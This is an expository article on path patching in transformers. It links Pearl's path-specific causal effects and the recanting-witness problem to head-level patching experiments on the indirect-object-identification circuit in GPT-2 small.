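# Path patching as estimation of path-specific causal effects in transformers

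## Transformers as causal graphs, and what a path-specific effect is

Path patching is a method for tracing how information moves through a transformer, the neural network behind most large language models. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the signal on selected internal connections with the signal from a second prompt, keeps the other routes as they were, and records how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to identify which computations inside a network produce a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 while studying how OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) generalised it to any set of routes through any network.

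Path patching measures a path-specific effect, which is the part of a cause's influence that reaches the outcome along chosen paths. Statisticians developed this idea before transformers existed, to study drugs, hiring decisions and job training, where the effect is often impossible to measure. The definition applies almost unchanged to neural networks, where the main obstacle to measuring the effect disappears.

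### The network as a graph

A transformer language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It first converts each token into a vector, called the embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which starts as the embedding, and every component of the network adds its output to that stream. No component overwrites the stream, so a later component can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

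Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (a small feedforward network) transforms the vector at a single position. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads followed by one MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}(x^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

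After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final residual state into logits.

An attention head uses the stream in three separate ways. From the current position $i$ it computes a query vector $q_i$, and from each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key sets the weight on each position,

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

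where $d_h$ is the length of the vectors, and the head's output is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ multiplied by an output matrix. A change in the query or the keys alters which positions contribute. A change in the values alters what they contribute. For this reason a head has three inputs in the graph, and a researcher can patch each of them separately.

Programmers usually implement the heads of a layer as one large matrix product, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head independently and adding the results. This equivalence justifies treating a single head as a node.

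Before each block, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the residual stream, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Ferrando and colleagues note that this is a linear map plus a constant if the standard deviation is held fixed. But in an actual run the standard deviation depends on the whole stream, so changing one component's output slightly rescales every other component's contribution to the block's input.

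The resulting graph has heads and MLP blocks as its nodes, as in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is part of the second's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, edges can connect nodes many layers apart. All edges point forward, so the graph is directed and acyclic. The five models that Li and Subramani study have between 234 nodes (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B).

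Even a toy model has many edges. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 edges (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) in a transformer with two attention blocks, because each block takes input from everything before it. The count rises to 23 if the query and key computations are treated as separate nodes.

Paths multiply much faster. A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output, and at every block a signal can either go through the block or skip past it along the stream. Ferrando and colleagues expand a simplified two-layer model, in which each layer is just a matrix, into four terms:

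$$f(x) = xW_U + xW_1W_U + xW_2W_U + xW_1W_2W_U.$$

The first term skips both layers, the next two pass through one layer each, and the last passes through both. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) starts from the general linear case, in which $L$ residual blocks give $2^L$ input-to-output paths. GPT-2 small has 24 such blocks, so it has about 16.8 million paths by this count. If we count heads individually, each layer has thirteen routes past the attention stage and two past the MLP, which gives $26^{12}$ paths, or roughly $10^{17}$, without distinguishing token positions or the three inputs of a head. Nobody patches all of these individually, so a path patching experiment always starts with a choice of which paths to test.

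In the linear case, the output is the sum of the path terms. A real transformer has nonlinear attention, MLPs and normalisation, so a path is only a route along which a change can travel, and its effect can depend on what arrives along other paths.

### Paired prompts and activation patching

A causal effect requires a cause that varies, and here the cause is the prompt. For example, the correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A second prompt might use three different names, so that no name repeats and the text no longer determines the answer. Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. They usually score the output by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one.

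The terms "clean" and "corrupted" describe a prompt's content, while "reference" and "counterfactual" describe its role in the experiment. Selected paths carry activations from the counterfactual input, and all other paths keep their activations from the reference input. When the clean prompt is the reference, the experiment measures what the model loses when the selected paths carry corrupted activations (noising). When the corrupted prompt is the reference, it measures what the model regains when those paths carry clean activations (denoising).

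Activation patching is the simpler relative of path patching. The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual input and stores the output of one component $c$. In a second run, on the reference input, the stored value takes the place of the component's own output, and everything downstream recomputes. With $Y$ for the logit difference, $x_r$ for the reference input and $x_c$ for the counterfactual input, the measured effect is

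$$Y\big(x_r \mid do(c = c(x_c))\big) - Y(x_r),$$

where $do$ marks a value that the experimenter imposes.

Some researchers patch in zeros, random noise or an average over many prompts instead of a value from one counterfactual prompt. These choices can measure a component's importance, but they fit less well with the causal definitions below. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that no input produces the average activation, so patching it in does not correspond to any change of input.

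Activation patching measures a component's total effect, because the component's new output reaches every later node, but it doesn't show which of those nodes mattered. The input to each later node is a sum that includes the component's output, so a researcher can replace the reference output with the counterfactual one in a single node's input and leave the other nodes' inputs unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues call this edge patching, and path patching extends it to chains of edges. The component whose output changes is the sender, and the particular input that receives the change (a query, a key, a value or the final residual state) is the receiver. Components in between are either frozen at their reference values or recomputed so that they respond to the patch.

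### Total, direct and indirect effects

The need to separate causal routes arose outside machine learning. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis through its chemistry but also prevent it by preventing pregnancy, which is a risk factor. The pill's total effect combines the two, so it could be zero even when the effect along each route is strong.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that work for nonlinear systems. Let $X$ be the cause, $Z$ an intermediate variable (a mediator) and $Y$ the outcome, and let $X$ move from a reference value $x^*$ to a new value $x$. Write $Y_x$ for the value that $Y$ takes when an experimenter sets $X$ to $x$. Then

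- the total effect is $E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*})$;
- the natural direct effect is $E(Y_{x, Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*})$, where $X$ changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had under $x^*$;
- the natural indirect effect is $E(Y_{x^*, Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$, where $X$ stays put and the mediator takes the value it would have had under $x$.

Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects recovery. To measure the natural direct effect, one gives each patient the drug but holds aspirin at the dose that patient would take without the drug. To measure the natural indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin dose they would take with the drug. The controlled direct effect differs from the natural one in that the experimenter sets everyone's aspirin to the same chosen dose. The indirect effect has no controlled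 counterpart, because fixing other variables cannot shut off the direct link from the drug to recovery.

In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. If $M = 4X$ and $Y = 2M + 3X$, then changing $X$ from 0 to 1 changes $M$ from 0 to 4 and $Y$ from 0 to 11, so the total effect is 11. The indirect effect is the change in $Y$ when $X$ stays at 0 in the equation for $Y$ but $M$ takes its new value of 4, which is 8. The direct effect is the change in $Y$ when $M$ stays at 0 and $X$ becomes 1, which is 3.

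The starting state also makes no difference in this example. With everything switched on, $Y$ is 11, and setting $M$ back to 0 lowers it to 3, a loss of the same 8 as before. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of moving from $x^*$ to $x$ equals the indirect effect of that move minus the direct effect of the reverse move. In the example, the reverse direct effect is 8 − 11 = −3, and 8 − (−3) = 11. In a linear system, reversing a change always flips the sign of its effect, so subtracting the reverse direct effect is the same as adding the forward one. With a nonlinear equation for $Y$, such as one containing the product of $M$ and $X$, the reverse effect need not be the negative of the forward one, so the direct and indirect effects of the same move need not sum to the total effect.

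The choice of background therefore matters, and authors disagree about which one "natural indirect effect" implies. Pearl's formula holds the direct route at the reference value. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, use the same name for the effect with the treatment switched on, $E\{Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))\}$. In Robins and Greenland's older terminology, Pearl's version is the pure indirect effect and the other is the total indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note the disagreement in a footnote and adopt the treatment-on version, arguing that interpretability researchers mostly corrupt a clean run. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, like Pearl, use the name with the reference input as background.

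Pearl's formula and the treatment-on formula describe the same patched run and differ only in sign when the clean prompt is the reference, but they describe different runs when the corrupted prompt is the reference. The names "noising effect" and "denoising effect" are safer because they specify the background.

| Quantity | What the rest of the model sees | What goes into component $M$ | Formula |
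|---|---|---|---|
| Noising effect | clean prompt | corrupted value | $Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, M(\text{corrupted}))$ |
| Denoising effect | corrupted prompt | clean value | $Y(\text{corrupted}, M(\text{clean})) - Y(\text{corrupted})$ |

In the linear example both equal 8. Where they differ, the gap between them is the interaction.

### Effects along chosen paths

Direct and indirect effects split the routes into two bundles. Pearl's paper ends with a definition that allows any bundle, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, restate it in terms of an effect subgraph, a selected set of edges $g$ within the full causal graph. Each variable $V_i$ is a function $f_i$ of its parents, the variables with an edge into it. Divide those parents into the ones that arrive along selected edges, $pa_i(g)$, and the rest, $pa_i(\bar g)$. Then replace every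 parent in the second group by the constant it would equal in the reference condition:

$$f_i^{\,g}\big(pa_i(g)\big) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i(\bar g)^*\big).$$

The path-specific effect of $X$ on $Y$ is the total effect of $X$ on $Y$ in this modified model. Selected edges carry the counterfactual input and all other edges carry the reference. (The full definition also gives each function a term for unobserved background factors, which will matter shortly.)

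Pearl works through a case with four variables. $X$ feeds $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ feeds $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ feeds $Y$. To isolate the route $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, one computes

$$Y = f_Y\big(z^*,\; f_W(f_Z(x),\, x^*)\big)$$

and subtracts the value of $Y$ under $x^*$. $W$ receives the new $Z$ but the old $X$. $Y$ receives the new $W$ but the old $Z$. Holding $Z$ or $W$ constant outright would not do, since both have to change for the signal to get through. In the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's gloss, the effect is how far a change in the cause would change the outcome if the influence travelled only by that path (Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* builds on Pearl's construction).

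Most causal experiments assign a value to a variable, but path-specific effects require control over which signal each mechanism receives as input. Pearl suggested that this second kind of manipulation might be the more fundamental one. Activation patching is the first kind, since it assigns a value to a component's output, while path patching is the second, since it controls which version of that output each receiving component gets.

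Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe their patched output as a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect, though strictly the effect is the difference between that output and the output on the reference input. They divide paths into "important" and "unimportant" and give the counterfactual input to the unimportant ones, to test the claim that changing them makes no difference. Their unimportant paths are therefore Pearl's selected paths, which can confuse readers who come from causal inference.

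### The recanting witness

In Pearl's four-variable formula, $Z$ appears twice, with its new value on the way to $W$ and its old value on the way to $Y$. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a person who tells different stories to different listeners. Formally, it is a variable $R$, other than the cause, that lies on a selected path from the cause and from which one selected path and one unselected path lead to the outcome.

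Their medical example concerns AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Everything in the model except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose a doctor wants to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia must then take its with-AZT value where it affects survival directly and its without-AZT value where it determines antibiotic use. This makes pneumonia a recanting witness, so in general no experiment on patients can answer the question. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Headaches and painkillers can both keep their without-AZT values, so no variable needs two values at once.

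The calculation requires the joint distribution of whether a patient would get pneumonia with AZT and whether the same patient would get it without AZT. To prove that experiments do not determine this distribution, Avin and colleagues construct two populations that no experiment can tell apart. Each population has three equally common hidden types of individual, whose $R$ responds to treatment as follows:

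| Hidden type | Population 1: $R$ untreated, treated | Population 2: $R$ untreated, treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both populations, two thirds of untreated individuals and one third of treated individuals have $R = 1$, so a randomised trial of any size gives the same figures for both. Suppose $R$ reaches the outcome by two routes, one carrying its treated value and the other its untreated value, and the outcome is 1 if either value is 1 or if a fair coin lands on 1. In population 1, everybody has $R = 1$ either when treated or when untreated, so the outcome is always 1. In population 2, the third type has $R = 0$ in both cases and depends on the coin, so the probability that the outcome is 1 is 5/6. The path-specific effects differ although all the experimental data agree, which means the effect is not identifiable.

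Human data are insufficient even without a recanting witness, because nobody can observe both a person's response under one treatment and the same person's mediator under another. Steen and Vansteelandt call expressions like $Y(a, M(a'))$, which combine the two, cross-world quantities. For simple direct and indirect effects, analysts assume that the two are statistically independent, which no study design can verify. Avin and colleagues show that in models with independent background factors, a path-specific effect is identifiable exactly when no recanting witness exists, though they mention linear models as an exception. The same restriction appears in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (July 2026), which considers two intermediate variables and lists four paths from cause to outcome, two of which are not identifiable in general without stronger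 assumptions.

Path-specific effects can be computed in a transformer even though it fails this standard. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every component one might patch, because earlier outputs can always bypass it. But the proof above depends on facts about individuals that experimenters cannot observe, such as how a patient who took AZT would have responded without it, and a network with a fixed forward pass has no such hidden facts. The researcher knows every component's function in full, so they can evaluate it on both prompts, store both results, and send each one to a different receiver.

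Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. Wherever several later nodes use the same output, they copy the part of the graph that computes it, so that each user has a private copy. For a network with two layer functions $f_0$ and $f_1$ and skip connections, the expanded form is

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Each of the four paths now has its own copy of the input. When all four copies equal $x$, the formula gives the original network. To patch only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, we set $x_3$ to the counterfactual input and the others to the reference input. For example, if $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ multiplies its input by 5, the reference input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 2, then the reference output is 5 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 18. In the patched run, $f_0$, the recanting witness, is computed twice, giving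 4 for $f_1$ and 2 for the final sum. The output is 5 × (4 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 28, so the path-specific effect is 10.

Copying also lets a researcher choose what to patch more finely than marking edges does. If two selected edges enter a component and two leave it, the effect subgraph contains all four chains through that component. With separate copies, the researcher can patch any of the four without the others.

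In a network, the recanting witness still affects how a path-specific effect should be interpreted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take its presence as a reason to doubt that patching one component isolates that component's own contribution, since the result may depend on what the bypass carries at the same time. This concern is fair, but the effect for a given pair of prompts can still be computed exactly, apart from rounding, with a handful of forward passes.

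"Estimation" in path patching therefore means averaging an exactly computable quantity over prompts. The target is

$$E_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\big[\,Y_{\text{patched}}(x_r, x_c) - Y(x_r)\,\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of prompt pairs, and the researcher approximates it with a finite sample. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace the outputs of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with their values on corrupted prompts, for instance, the logit difference falls by 3.68 on average over 1,000 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.15. That interval covers only the luck of the draw among prompts of the same design. A different rule for pairing prompts changes $D$, and with it the quantity under estimation, which is why Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count the dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour.

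## From one attention head to the output

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from the output to trace how GPT-2 small solves the IOI task. They first took the model's 144 attention heads one at a time and measured how much each affects the final logits along paths that pass through no other head. This is the simplest use of path patching because the receiver is the final residual state, which is followed only by the last normalisation and the unembedding.

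### The task and its counterfactual prompts

In the IOI example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name, John, is the subject (S), and Mary is the indirect object (IO). Wang and colleagues write S1 and S2 for the two occurrences of the subject, and END for the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

The prompts were generated from 15 sentence templates, with first names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a short list of common words. Each template has two versions, one with IO before S1 and one with S1 before IO, so the order of the names does not predict the answer. Every inserted word is a single token, so any two prompts from the same template line up position by position. Patching needs this alignment because it copies a vector from a position in one run to the same position in another.

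Averaged over 100,000 prompts, the model's logit difference is 3.56. At that value, IO is about 35 times as probable as S. The model gives IO a higher probability than S on 99.3% of the prompts, but the average probability of IO is only 49%, since words such as "the" and "them" could also come next. The logit difference compares only the two names, so those words don't affect it.

The counterfactual inputs come from a second distribution, which Wang and colleagues call p_ABC. A p_ABC prompt has the same template but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The score is still the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Neither name appears in the new prompt, so we would expect the score to be near zero on average and the total effect to remove roughly all of the 3.56.

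Other researchers swap the names instead. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) illustrates path patching with two prompts that differ only at S2, so the correct answer to one is the wrong answer to the other. The TransformerLens tutorial *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses eight prompts of this kind, and swapping the names moves the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. The total effect is then about twice as large as with p_ABC, but the swapped prompt still contains a repeated name. A component that detects only whether a name repeats would give the same output on both prompts, so patching it would show no effect. p_ABC removes the repetition, so the component's output changes and patching it can show an effect.

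### The four forward passes

Layers and heads in GPT-2 small are numbered from 0, so "9.9" is head 9 in layer 9, and the last layer is layer 11. The algorithm below uses 9.9 as the sender and the final residual state as the receiver.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the reference prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run the model on the reference prompt again, but replace the output of 9.9 with its counterfactual value and hold the other 143 heads at their reference values. Let the MLPs and the normalisation layers recompute. Save the value that the receiver takes.
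4. Run the model on the reference prompt once more, insert the saved value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute. Compare the logit difference with the one from the second pass.

The third and fourth passes are separate because they treat later heads differently. In the third pass, those heads stay frozen so that the change can't reach the receiver through them. In the fourth pass, they must respond to the effects of the change in the receiver. This matters when the receiver is the query, key or value of a head in the middle of the network. When the receiver is the final residual state, no heads come after it, and the fourth pass gives the same logits as the third. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software framework for such experiments, therefore uses a single patched pass for the head-to-output test.

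The first two passes are the same for every sender, so with this shortcut a sweep over all 144 heads takes 146 passes per prompt pair. For 200 pairs that is 29,200 passes, which is not much for a model this small.

Wang and colleagues patched each head only at the END position. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, do the same in the larger model Llama 2 and explain why this is enough. Only attention carries information between token positions, so with every other head frozen, a change the sender makes at an earlier position cannot reach END. Patching the sender at all positions would therefore give exactly the same next-word logits.

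### The path-specific effect behind the algorithm

In this experiment the reference is the IOI prompt and the counterfactual is its p_ABC partner, so the direction is noising. If $h$ is the sender's output and $H_{-h}$ stands for the outputs of all the other heads, the quantity is

$$E\Big[\,Y\big(x_r \mid do(h = h(x_c),\; H_{-h} = H_{-h}(x_r))\big) - Y(x_r)\Big].$$

Wang and colleagues estimate the effect by averaging over more than 200 pairs. They report the change in the logit difference, so a head that supports the correct answer gets a negative number. The noising effect has the opposite sign because it is defined as a loss.

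The selected edges include every route from the prompt to the sender, because the sender's new value comes from a complete run on the counterfactual prompt. From the sender, the signal can reach the final residual state directly or through one or more MLPs in the sender's layer or later layers.

The blocked edges lead from the sender, or from an MLP that has received its signal, into the queries, keys and values of later heads, so these heads keep the outputs they had on the reference prompt. The rest of the network also carries the reference input. A head in layer 5 that feeds both 9.9 and the final residual state passes its counterfactual output to 9.9 and its reference output to the final state, which makes it a recanting witness. These two outputs come from the first two passes.

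Wang and colleagues call the result the head's direct effect on the logits, where "direct" means "through no other attention head". The experiment gives one number per head for all such paths together, including those that pass through MLPs. After 9.9 writes to the residual stream, the signal can go through or around each of the MLPs in layers 9, 10 and 11. That makes 2³ = 8 paths, only one of which avoids all three MLPs. A head in layer 11 has two paths, while a head in layer 0 has 2¹² = 4,096.

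*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which proposes a method for isolating single paths, notes that path patching ablates a set of paths that share certain edges. In the IOI work, Wang and colleagues bundled paths deliberately because they wanted to explain the attention heads and did not study the MLPs. Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, later wrote that the MLPs always act as black boxes in its experiments. The results therefore show which heads the information leaves last on its way to the output, but not what the MLPs do with it afterwards.

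### Name movers and negative name movers

Only a few heads have a large direct effect, and all of them are in the last three layers. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowers the logit difference, so on a normal prompt these heads raise the correct name's logit relative to the wrong one's. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 sharply raises the difference, so these two heads normally have the opposite effect.

In a different experiment, Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied activation patching to each head, with p_ABC prompts as the counterfactual. Patching head 11.10 raised the logit difference by 0.83 on average over 1,000 pairs. This is a total effect, but it equals the head's direct effect because no attention layer comes after layer 11.

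Wang and colleagues looked at where the three helpful heads attend and what they write, because the patching results don't show how the heads produce these effects. Their attention weight from END to the IO token averages 0.59. The more weight a head places on a name, the further its output points in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 prompts.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the three heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP and multiplied it by each head's value and output matrices, which simulates the head attending only to that token. They converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for each of the three heads, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these heads name mover heads because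 they attend to a name and copy it to the output.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction and so lower the score of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the matrices and repeated the copying test, the two heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads and guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when those predictions are wrong. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), McDougall and colleagues have since identified 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word when the model is already about to repeat it from earlier in the text. If so, the output of 10.7 depends on what the name movers in layer 9 have written.

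Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced the result when they repeated the sweep with their own software. The three name movers had the three strongest negative effects, and 10.7 and 11.10 had the two strongest positive ones. Average attention to IO was 0.812 for 9.9, 0.742 for 9.6 and 0.460 for 10.0. They caution that attention patterns and copying scores describe what a head tends to do and do not prove that it copied the answer in the original run. I give more weight to the two tests combined, because the patching experiment shows an effect on the answer and the copying test suggests a mechanism that fits it.

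Merullo and colleagues used the same procedure on GPT-2 medium and found a similar set of mover heads, along with one negative mover, head 19.1. This head lowers the score of the name it attends to. Because it attends to S2 instead of IO, it lowers the score of the wrong name, and it contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. A negative mover can therefore raise or lower the logit difference depending on where it attends, so the sign of a patching effect does not by itself identify the type of head.

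The recipe also works on tasks unrelated to names. Zhang and colleagues prompted Llama 2 to translate single words, and built counterfactual prompts by replacing the target language's name with a word such as "Nothing". They counted a head as crucial if patching it changed the correct token's logit by more than 1%. Fewer than 5% of the heads qualified.

### Four measurements of one head

Small changes to the procedure give a different quantity, which is easy to see in a toy model. Suppose a head outputs $h$, a later MLP outputs $m = 2h$, a later head outputs $g = 4 - h$, and the score is $Y = h + m + g$. On the reference prompt, $h = 3$, so the score is $3 + 6 + 1 = 10$. On the counterfactual prompt, $h = 1$.

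| Measurement | Later heads | Later MLPs | Quantity | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pass path patching | frozen | recomputed | effect along all paths that avoid other heads | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, a loss of 6 |
| Activation patching | recomputed | recomputed | total effect of the head | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, a loss of 4 |
| Path patching with frozen MLPs | frozen | frozen | effect along the single edge to the output | 1 + 6 + 1 = 8, a loss of 2 |
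| Projection onto the vocabulary | no patched run | no patched run | what the head itself adds to the score | 3 |

**Frozen MLPs.** If the MLPs also stay at their reference values, only one of the eight paths from head 9.9 remains, the direct path along the residual stream. The final state is then the reference state plus $h(x_c) - h(x_r)$, and the last normalisation and the unembedding turn it into logits. Bayat Makou and colleagues offer this as an option in their software, although their IOI sweep recomputes the MLPs.

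Published descriptions do not always make clear which version the researchers ran. Merullo and colleagues first describe an algorithm that freezes every downstream component except the receivers, then add that in practice they recompute the MLPs. Zhang and colleagues give pseudocode in which every component except the sender keeps its reference value, but in their text they allow the signal to pass through MLPs. The two versions can give different numbers for the same head, as the toy model shows.

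**Projection.** The head's output can also be converted to logits without any patching, a technique known as direct logit attribution. For the logit difference, the formula is

$$\frac{h(x_r)\cdot(w_{IO} - w_S)}{\sigma(x_r)},$$

where $w_{IO}$ and $w_S$ are the unembedding vectors of the two names, adjusted for the fixed linear parts of the last normalisation, and $\sigma(x_r)$ is the standard deviation of the final residual state in the ordinary run. On the eight prompts in the TransformerLens tutorial, this gives 2.99 for head 9.9, out of a total logit difference of 3.55.

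The projection involves no counterfactual prompt, so it does not measure the effect of changing the input. It equals the loss that would follow from replacing the head's output with zero along the single direct edge, with $\sigma$ held fixed. If we patch in the p_ABC value along that edge instead, and still hold $\sigma$ fixed, the loss is

$$\frac{\big(h(x_r) - h(x_c)\big)\cdot(w_{IO} - w_S)}{\sigma(x_r)}.$$

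The projection and the patching effect agree if the head's output on the counterfactual prompt favours neither IO nor S. This is plausible for a name mover, which would copy some third name from a p_ABC prompt. But a head that always favours one of the two names would have a large projection but a small patching effect. Holding $\sigma$ fixed is a mild approximation here. In the TransformerLens tutorial, setting head 9.9's output to zero and letting later heads respond changes $\sigma$ by about 4%.

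If later heads recompute their outputs, the experiment becomes ordinary activation patching and measures the total effect of head 9.9. Only the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to the change, because the other heads in layer 9 run in parallel with 9.9. If zeroing 9.9 removed only its own contribution of 2.99, the logit difference in the tutorial would fall from 3.55 to 0.57. It actually falls to 2.92, because later heads make up for most of the loss.

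Vaidyanathan and colleagues find an average loss of only 0.294 when they replace 9.9's activations with p_ABC activations instead of zeros. This total effect ranks 9.9 twelfth among the 144 heads, although it is one of the three heads that make the largest direct contributions to the correct name in the output.

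## From head to head: choosing the receiver

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, but their direct effects on the output don't explain why they attend to "Mary" and not "John". To find out, Wang and colleagues made the name movers the receivers and again tested each earlier head as a sender. They then used the heads they found as the next receivers, and repeated the process until they reached heads in the first few layers.

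### Queries, keys and values as receivers

When the receiver is an attention head, the researcher has to choose which of its query, key and value inputs receive the change. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting connections query, key and value composition. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what information it moves from those positions.

This choice also determines the token position, because a head that writes at END computes its query at END but takes its keys and values from the positions it reads. As in the sweep to the output, the researcher patches the sender at the receiver's position.

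For the name movers, Wang and colleagues chose the queries at END. They already knew that these heads copy the names they attend to, so they did not study the values further. They also reasoned that the keys at the IO token hold little information about the task, because IO comes early in the sentence. GPT-2's architecture supports this argument because its heads attend only to the current and earlier positions, so nothing computed at "Mary" or at the first "John" can reflect which name comes up again later. But they report no sweep over the name movers' keys or values, so their trace would miss a head that matters only through those inputs.

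The table shows the findings from each step. S1+1 is the token after the first occurrence of the subject ("went" in the standard example). If patching lowers the logit difference, the sender normally supports the correct answer through that receiver.

| Sender | Receiver | Position | Effect of patching on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | queries of the name movers | END | lowers it |
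| 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | values of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S2 | lowers it |
| 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | keys of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S2 | lowers it |
| 0.1, 3.0 | keys of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S2 | raises it |
| 2.2, 4.11 | keys of 5.5, 6.9 | S1+1 | lowers it |

### The trace through the IOI circuit

**S-inhibition heads.** When Wang and colleagues patched heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. So in an ordinary run, these four heads, which they called S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers' attention away from the subject. Their average attention from END to S2 is 0.51.

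In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used activation patching to test what information these heads write. They replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had random names in the same places, only the information about position was still correct, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the prompts had the same subject but IO and S1 were swapped, only the information about the name was still correct, and the logit difference fell to −0.99. The heads' output therefore carries both the position and the name to avoid, and the position matters more.

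The model's weights offer separate evidence for this connection. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for how strongly one head's output matrix $W_1$ feeds a later head's input matrix $W_2$:

$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}.$$

The score for whole heads was too noisy to pick out even the known connections. Singular value decomposition was then used to split each head's matrix into 64 rank-one components. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to the query-key matrix of name mover 9.9. Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single S-inhibition head usually reduced 9.9's preference for IO over S1 by 7–14%, but deleting it from 7.3 made little difference. There were also strong components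 for the value route from 3.0 to 7.9, but no comparable result for the key route from previous-token heads to induction heads.

**Duplicate-token and induction heads.** The S-inhibition heads write the position of S1 but attend to S2, so some earlier head must have moved that position to S2, where they can read it through their values. The sweep over these values found four senders. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate-token heads, attend from S2 back to S1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to S1+1, as induction heads do. In text of the form A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises B's score as the next token. In the IOI circuit, the useful part of its output is a pointer to S1, not a prediction of "went". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the head produces this pointer.

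They checked that the position information comes from these heads. Patching the heads' outputs from prompts with an altered position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. With a different subject name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The name information in the S-inhibition heads' output must therefore have another source. It could come directly from the embedding of S2, which a sweep with only heads as senders would not show.

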